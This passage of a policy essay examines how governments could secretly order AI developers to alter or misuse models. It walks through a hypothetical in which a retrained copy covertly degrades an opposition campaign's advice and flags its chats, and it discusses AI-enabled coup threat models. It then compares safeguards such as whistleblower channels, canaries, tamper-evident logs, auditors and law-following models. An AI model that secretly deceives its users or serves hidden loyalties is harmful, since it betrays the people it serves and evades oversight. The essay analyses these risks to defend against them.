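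Outsiders can't prompt a model on a classified network. The agency running it can, but if that agency ordered the change, it has no reason to report what it finds. Giving independent auditors deeper access would solve this only if it covered the copy the agency uses. The auditors would also need enough time, since 240 person-hours weren't enough for those in Taylor and colleagues' study.

Most government-directed misuse might not involve a changed model. Of the six kinds of help a state might demand from an AI developer, only a changed model requires new weights. In Mali, a consultant used the same Claude as other customers to remove the warrant check from a surveillance platform. If an agency used an unaltered model to compile illegal dossiers on its critics, testing the model would not reveal the misuse. The evidence would be in the agency's prompts and the model's answers, and the agency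 controls both on a classified network.

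## Which safeguards could survive a secrecy order

When outsiders can't access an altered model, someone inside the developer or the government has to notice the misuse and report it. Most proposals for protecting AI models deal with hackers, criminals and foreign spies, and few consider threats from a government that the developer has to obey.

### Why customer checks miss the most powerful people

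Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do so.

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse or expose an illegal order. AI systems that do the same jobs could remove that check. The systems might be openly or secretly loyal to one leader, or a small group might keep the most capable models to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, but one using highly advanced AI might need only a few.

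Screening customers can help a developer ban a fraudster's account, but it does little against a president who demands access on national security grounds or a chief executive who demands an unmonitored model for his own use. Forethought therefore wants security measures that work even against the most senior insiders.

The report concerns AI far more capable than anything available when it came out in April 2025, but its point about the number of people involved also applies to smaller abuses. Yahoo's email scanner became public because engineers and security staff knew about it and some objected. If AI agents had written the scanner, fewer people would have known about it.

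The report's assessment of contracts was too optimistic. It counted terms of service among the protections that are hard to remove, on the grounds that a government can't change them unilaterally. Ten months later, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to change Anthropic's terms unilaterally.

### The case for courts, Congress and inspectors

Intelligence officials and their supporters point out that surveillance stops working when its target hears of it. An engineer who sees only one technical task, and not the intelligence behind it, could easily mistake a lawful operation for a crime. If every employee could decide whether to expose an operation, the least informed one might get people killed. Judges, intelligence committees and inspectors general can read the whole file, and the law makes them responsible for overseeing such operations. On this view, a safeguard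 that lets a company's staff reveal a secret order is a security flaw.

This argument is persuasive for most orders, which are routine, but much less so when the person behind the misuse has power over the people who are supposed to find it. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and they have often uncovered abuses only years later. The FISA Court depends heavily on what the government tells it.

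Members of Congress can also know about a problem without being able to tell the public. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't explain what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, but few have used that protection to reveal secrets since Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971.

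Forethought also wants oversight by legislators, including several from each major party, so the two sides agree on more than it seems. But legislators can act only if someone tells them about a secret order or they happen to discover it.

### One order, step by step

Suppose officials want to weaken an opposition campaign before an election. They tell an American developer that foreign agents have infiltrated the campaign, and order it to switch the campaign's accounts to a retrained copy of its model. The copy mostly behaves normally, but it gives slightly worse strategic advice and flags useful conversations for an agency. Officials call this technical assistance under a FISA order. FISA doesn't authorize making the advice worse, but the paperwork is classified and looks genuine.

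| Step | Who knows | Whom they may tell | Who loses the chance to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general counsel receives the order | Counsel and perhaps the chief executive | A cleared outside lawyer, the FISA Court, and staff needed for the work | Users, reporters and other AI companies |
| Three cleared engineers retrain a copy | The engineers, perhaps without the real reason | Each other, counsel, and possibly an inspector general | Colleagues who normally review code and training data |
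| An engineer redirects the campaign's accounts | The same group and someone who runs the servers | The same people | Outside researchers, who still reach the normal model |
| Counsel restricts the logs | The same group and whoever manages the records | Counsel, or an inspector with legal access | The security team and the company's usual auditors |

By the end, perhaps seven people at the company know. None of them has to be corrupt. Counsel may believe the story about foreign agents, and each engineer may see only part of the work. Campaign staff could still notice a difference if they compared the model's advice with answers from a private account. The security team might spot the odd routing, as Yahoo's team spotted the scanner, but an executive could close the inquiry.

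An executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. An engineer could argue that this makes the secrecy invalid, but would risk prison if a court disagreed.

Officials could use a national security letter (NSL) to get only the names behind the campaign's accounts. Counsel and one person on the records team might be the only employees who knew about the letter. They could talk to a lawyer, but the gag has no written exception for Congress or an inspector general. The model would stay the same, so testing it would not reveal the letter.

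Officials could use a Section 702 directive to monitor a foreign consultant abroad who advises a political campaign. Using him as a pretext to watch an American would be illegal, but the developer's staff could not recognise the abuse because they would see only an account to copy. Only people with access to the agency's reasons, such as Justice Department reviewers, could recognise it.

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), officials might instead demand an unrestricted model and compile dossiers on campaign staff themselves. More employees would know about a supply order, and they could tell a reporter unless officials classified the order or a contract required silence. But the misuse would happen on a classified network, where the developer couldn't see it.

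In China, the equivalent target might be a group of dissidents, and one demand could cover their names, their conversations and the retrained copy of the model. Managers, engineers and perhaps the company's party committee would know about the demand. They could complain to the authorities but would risk an espionage charge if they told a foreign journalist. Researchers abroad could examine the developer's published weights, but the dissidents would be using the retrained copy.

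### Going to court

The company has a legal route to a judge, who would very likely reject the retrained copy after reading an accurate description of it. Judicial review is the strongest existing safeguard in the hypothetical case.

A court challenge to a secret order depends almost entirely on the developer that receives it, because the people affected don't know there is anything to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government had monitored them. The developer may have little reason to bring a challenge itself, since it has legal immunity if it complies with a FISA order and may have a large government contract to protect.

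A developer could make a legal challenge more likely by publicly promising to contest every demand to alter a model. It could do this before any order arrives, when no gag would apply. Executives could still break the promise in secret, although the lawyers and engineers involved would know.

### Whistleblowers

Laws on AI whistleblowing mostly respond to secrecy that companies impose by contract, rather than to government secrecy orders. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained publicly about confidentiality agreements.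 Ordinary whistleblower laws hadn't helped them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal yet.

A legislature can stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement or firing an employee who discloses information, but that doesn't release the employee from a government's secrecy order.

#### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law that September, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk" to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The term covers the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful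 human oversight, or escapes control.

Sabotaging an election campaign meets none of these conditions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a crime a human directs the model to commit doesn't count, however large. The main protection also excludes contractors, and it is unclear which employees outside the safety team it covers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

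Under SB 53, "lawful activity of the federal government" also can't count as a catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly's list of the bill's amendments. An engineer would therefore have to judge whether a classified operation was lawful before knowing whether the law protected a report about it. Federal law also overrides SB 53, as does any federal contract whose terms strictly conflict with it.

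Its publication rules could help a little. A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a substantially modified frontier model, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of that duty. The developer may black out passages for national security but must describe what it removed, as far as secrecy permits. Outsiders would then at least know where to ask questions. However, light retraining might not count as a substantial modification.

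#### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, fits the hypothetical much better. It would protect employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, and would let them report to any member of Congress. Someone fired for reporting could get the job back with double the lost pay.

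But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and doesn't mention classified material or gag orders. If telling a senator would break a secrecy law, the engineer probably couldn't rely on the bill. That gap is unsurprising, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill as an answer to companies' own nondisclosure agreements.

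As of early June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

#### Channels for classified complaints

A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report classified wrongdoing. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later laws prohibit retaliation.

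In 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the advice of Justice Department lawyers. The channel worked only because the inspector general was willing to resist his superiors and tell the committees that the complaint existed. The complaint became public within weeks, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

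An AI engineer who works on an intelligence agency's contract can probably use the channel, but the law doesn't clearly cover one whose employer merely received a FISA order. A separate law protects defense contractors' staff who report lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general, with exceptions for intelligence work. A Senate bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House floor list for November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America.

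Going to the press is far riskier. Disclosing classified details of communications surveillance can bring up to ten years in prison, and breaking the gag order in a national security letter to obstruct an investigation can bring up to five. Neither offence has a public-interest defence.

Congress could fix part of this by letting anyone under a secrecy order report suspected misuse to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. Australia's law already has an exception for inspectors. Supporters of secret oversight should find this easy to accept, since they want these same officials to detect abuse. It wouldn't help if the inspector general had lost his job or the committees chose to do nothing.

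### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular public statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops making the statement, so readers can infer that it received one.

Apple said in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered business records. Reporters noticed in September 2014 that later reports had dropped the sentence. Apple might have received an order, or it might have rewritten its report because the Justice Department had changed the rules in January 2014 on what companies could publish.

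Reddit's case was a little clearer. In its report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received an NSL, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. It left this statement out of its next report, in March 2016. Chief executive Steve Huffman told users he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could reasonably infer that some order had arrived, but not which kind or whom it concerned.

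A warrant canary is a statement that a company has received no secret orders, which it removes if it receives one. Supporters argue that although the First Amendment may allow a gag order, it doesn't allow the government to make a company publish a lie. The government could reply that removing the statement by prior arrangement discloses the order. No published American ruling settles the question. Twitter's failed attempt to publish the exact number of national security orders it had received, including zeros, makes canaries look more doubtful for companies that have already received some. Australia has banned disclosing that warrants for journalists' phone and internet records exist or don't exist, which rules out canaries for those warrants.

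A large AI developer gains little from a warrant canary about national security letters, because one routine letter would end it. A statement that no government had ever ordered it to alter a model would be more informative, since such orders are presumably rare. If the statement disappeared, that would justify a much closer look at the company's models. But it would work only once, and the developer's lawyers might well advise against it.

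### More approvers, better logs and outside auditors

#### Several approvers

Forethought recommends splitting model development between teams, having several people review all the code, and keeping humans in charge of separate stages even after AI can do the work. Developers could also calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from a finished model's weights and store copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone changed the weights, the model's fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies.

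In the hypothetical, the lawyer would have to bring in more approvers or arrange an exemption. Each extra approver might refuse the work or insist on going to court. But they would all be under the same secrecy order, and officials would press for as few of them as possible. The public model would be unchanged, so the fingerprint would help only if somebody checked the copy that serves the campaign's accounts.

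#### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone deletes or edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. If an outsider regularly receives the latest code, even the developer can't rewrite the record without being caught.

Such a log can be useful without breaking secrecy, because the outsider holds only a meaningless string of characters while the developer keeps a reliable record for a future judge or inspector. But the log won't cover work that an engineer does on an unlogged machine, and it may be years before anyone asks to see it. Forethought also warns that security measures like these can reduce productivity or create legal risk, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. Banerjee and Aarne consider secure infrastructure, including tamper-proof logging, significantly underdeveloped. All four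 of their policy recommendations rely on the US government.

Chips could produce part of the record themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could prove how much computing power a training run used, what data went into it or where the model had run. Such hardware might also let outside auditors test a model without seeing its weights. Protecting the chips against tampering by a state is an open problem, and a light retraining might use too little computing power to stand out.

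#### Cleared outside auditors

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose placing auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The government would also interview staff regularly and run a hotline with trained experts. An auditor with a security clearance who could inspect every copy of a model would have a fair chance of discovering the order in the hypothetical, particularly by comparing the list of approved training runs with the logs.

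However, these auditors would report to the federal government, which gave the order. They could also report to the intelligence committees and to members of both parties, along the lines Forethought suggests. But the executive branch grants security clearances and can revoke them, and courts rarely overrule it. Even people with access to the weights can miss a hidden change, as the auditing experiments showed.

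No American law that is certain to apply to the largest developers requires audits of this kind yet. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the amended bill.

### Published rules and models that refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Forethought wants users to always have access to these rules, and wants developers to report how well their models follow them. If the published rules say that a model never deceives its users to benefit someone else, no one can dismiss evidence of such deception as a design choice.

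Under a secrecy order, the developer could leave its published rules for the model online while the model broke them, so customers would be relying on a false statement. The company could argue, as with a warrant canary, that the government can't force it to keep publishing a lie. No court is known to have considered that argument for an AI model. Taking the rules down would also alert everyone.

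A more ambitious idea is to train models to obey the law even when their operators don't, an approach often called law-following AI. Forethought wants models to refuse to help with a coup, and wants those doing research inside companies to refuse to insert secret loyalties. In the hypothetical, an AI agent might decline to write the training examples that teach the copy to give bad advice. The engineers would then have to write the examples themselves or remove the agent's objections, which would take longer and might involve more people. Forethought also suggests that models could alert independent parties to an attempted coup.

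A model would often struggle to tell whether an order was lawful. It might see a genuine court order alongside a false story about foreign agents, much as the developer's lawyer did. Forethought asks what a model should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about the law. A model that follows its author's private intentions, or defers completely to a committee, gives that author or committee enormous power. A model that reads the text literally may let officials exploit a loophole. Forethought proposes testing models on a huge range of difficult cases, which should reduce these errors but can't eliminate them.

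The military's objection to tools that might refuse an order applies here. A model that contacted outsiders could also expose a legitimate operation, and on a classified network it would have no way to contact them.

Retraining can also remove the refusals, and developers often keep versions with few safeguards for internal research. Law-following is therefore most useful against officials who need a developer's standard model and can't easily change it. It doesn't stop an agency from copying conversations.

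### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "established" means that a law or ruling provides the safeguard. "Argued" means that lawyers or researchers have made a case for it but no court or known secret order has confirmed that it works. "Untested" means that nobody is publicly known to have relied on it against this kind of demand.

| Safeguard | NSL | FISA order or Section 702 directive | DPA order | Demand under Chinese law |
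|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court challenge | Established | Established, but in secret | Established, usually in open court | No clear route |
| Report to an inspector or Congress | Untested; the gag has no written exception | Established for intelligence agencies' staff and contractors; untested for others | Established for defense contractors, except on some intelligence work | A right to complain to the authorities is established on paper but untested |
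| SB 53 | Little help | Little help, since federal secrecy law prevails | Established, but only for the dangers it lists | No help |
| Proposed federal whistleblower act | Not law; silent on gags | Not law; silent on classified material | Not law; could help if the order is unclassified | No help |
| Warrant canary | Argued | Argued | Rarely needed, because the act has no gag | Untested and dangerous for staff |
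| Several approvers for model changes | Irrelevant | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tamper-evident logs | Untested | Untested | Untested, and of little use to the developer once an agency runs the model | Untested |
| Cleared outside auditors | Little help | Argued | Argued, if they can inspect the agency's copy | Untested |
| Published behaviour rules | Irrelevant | Argued, for altered models only | Argued | Argued, where outsiders can test the model |
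| Law-following model | Irrelevant | Argued, but no help against copying | Argued, until someone retrains it | Argued, but weak where the law permits the abuse |
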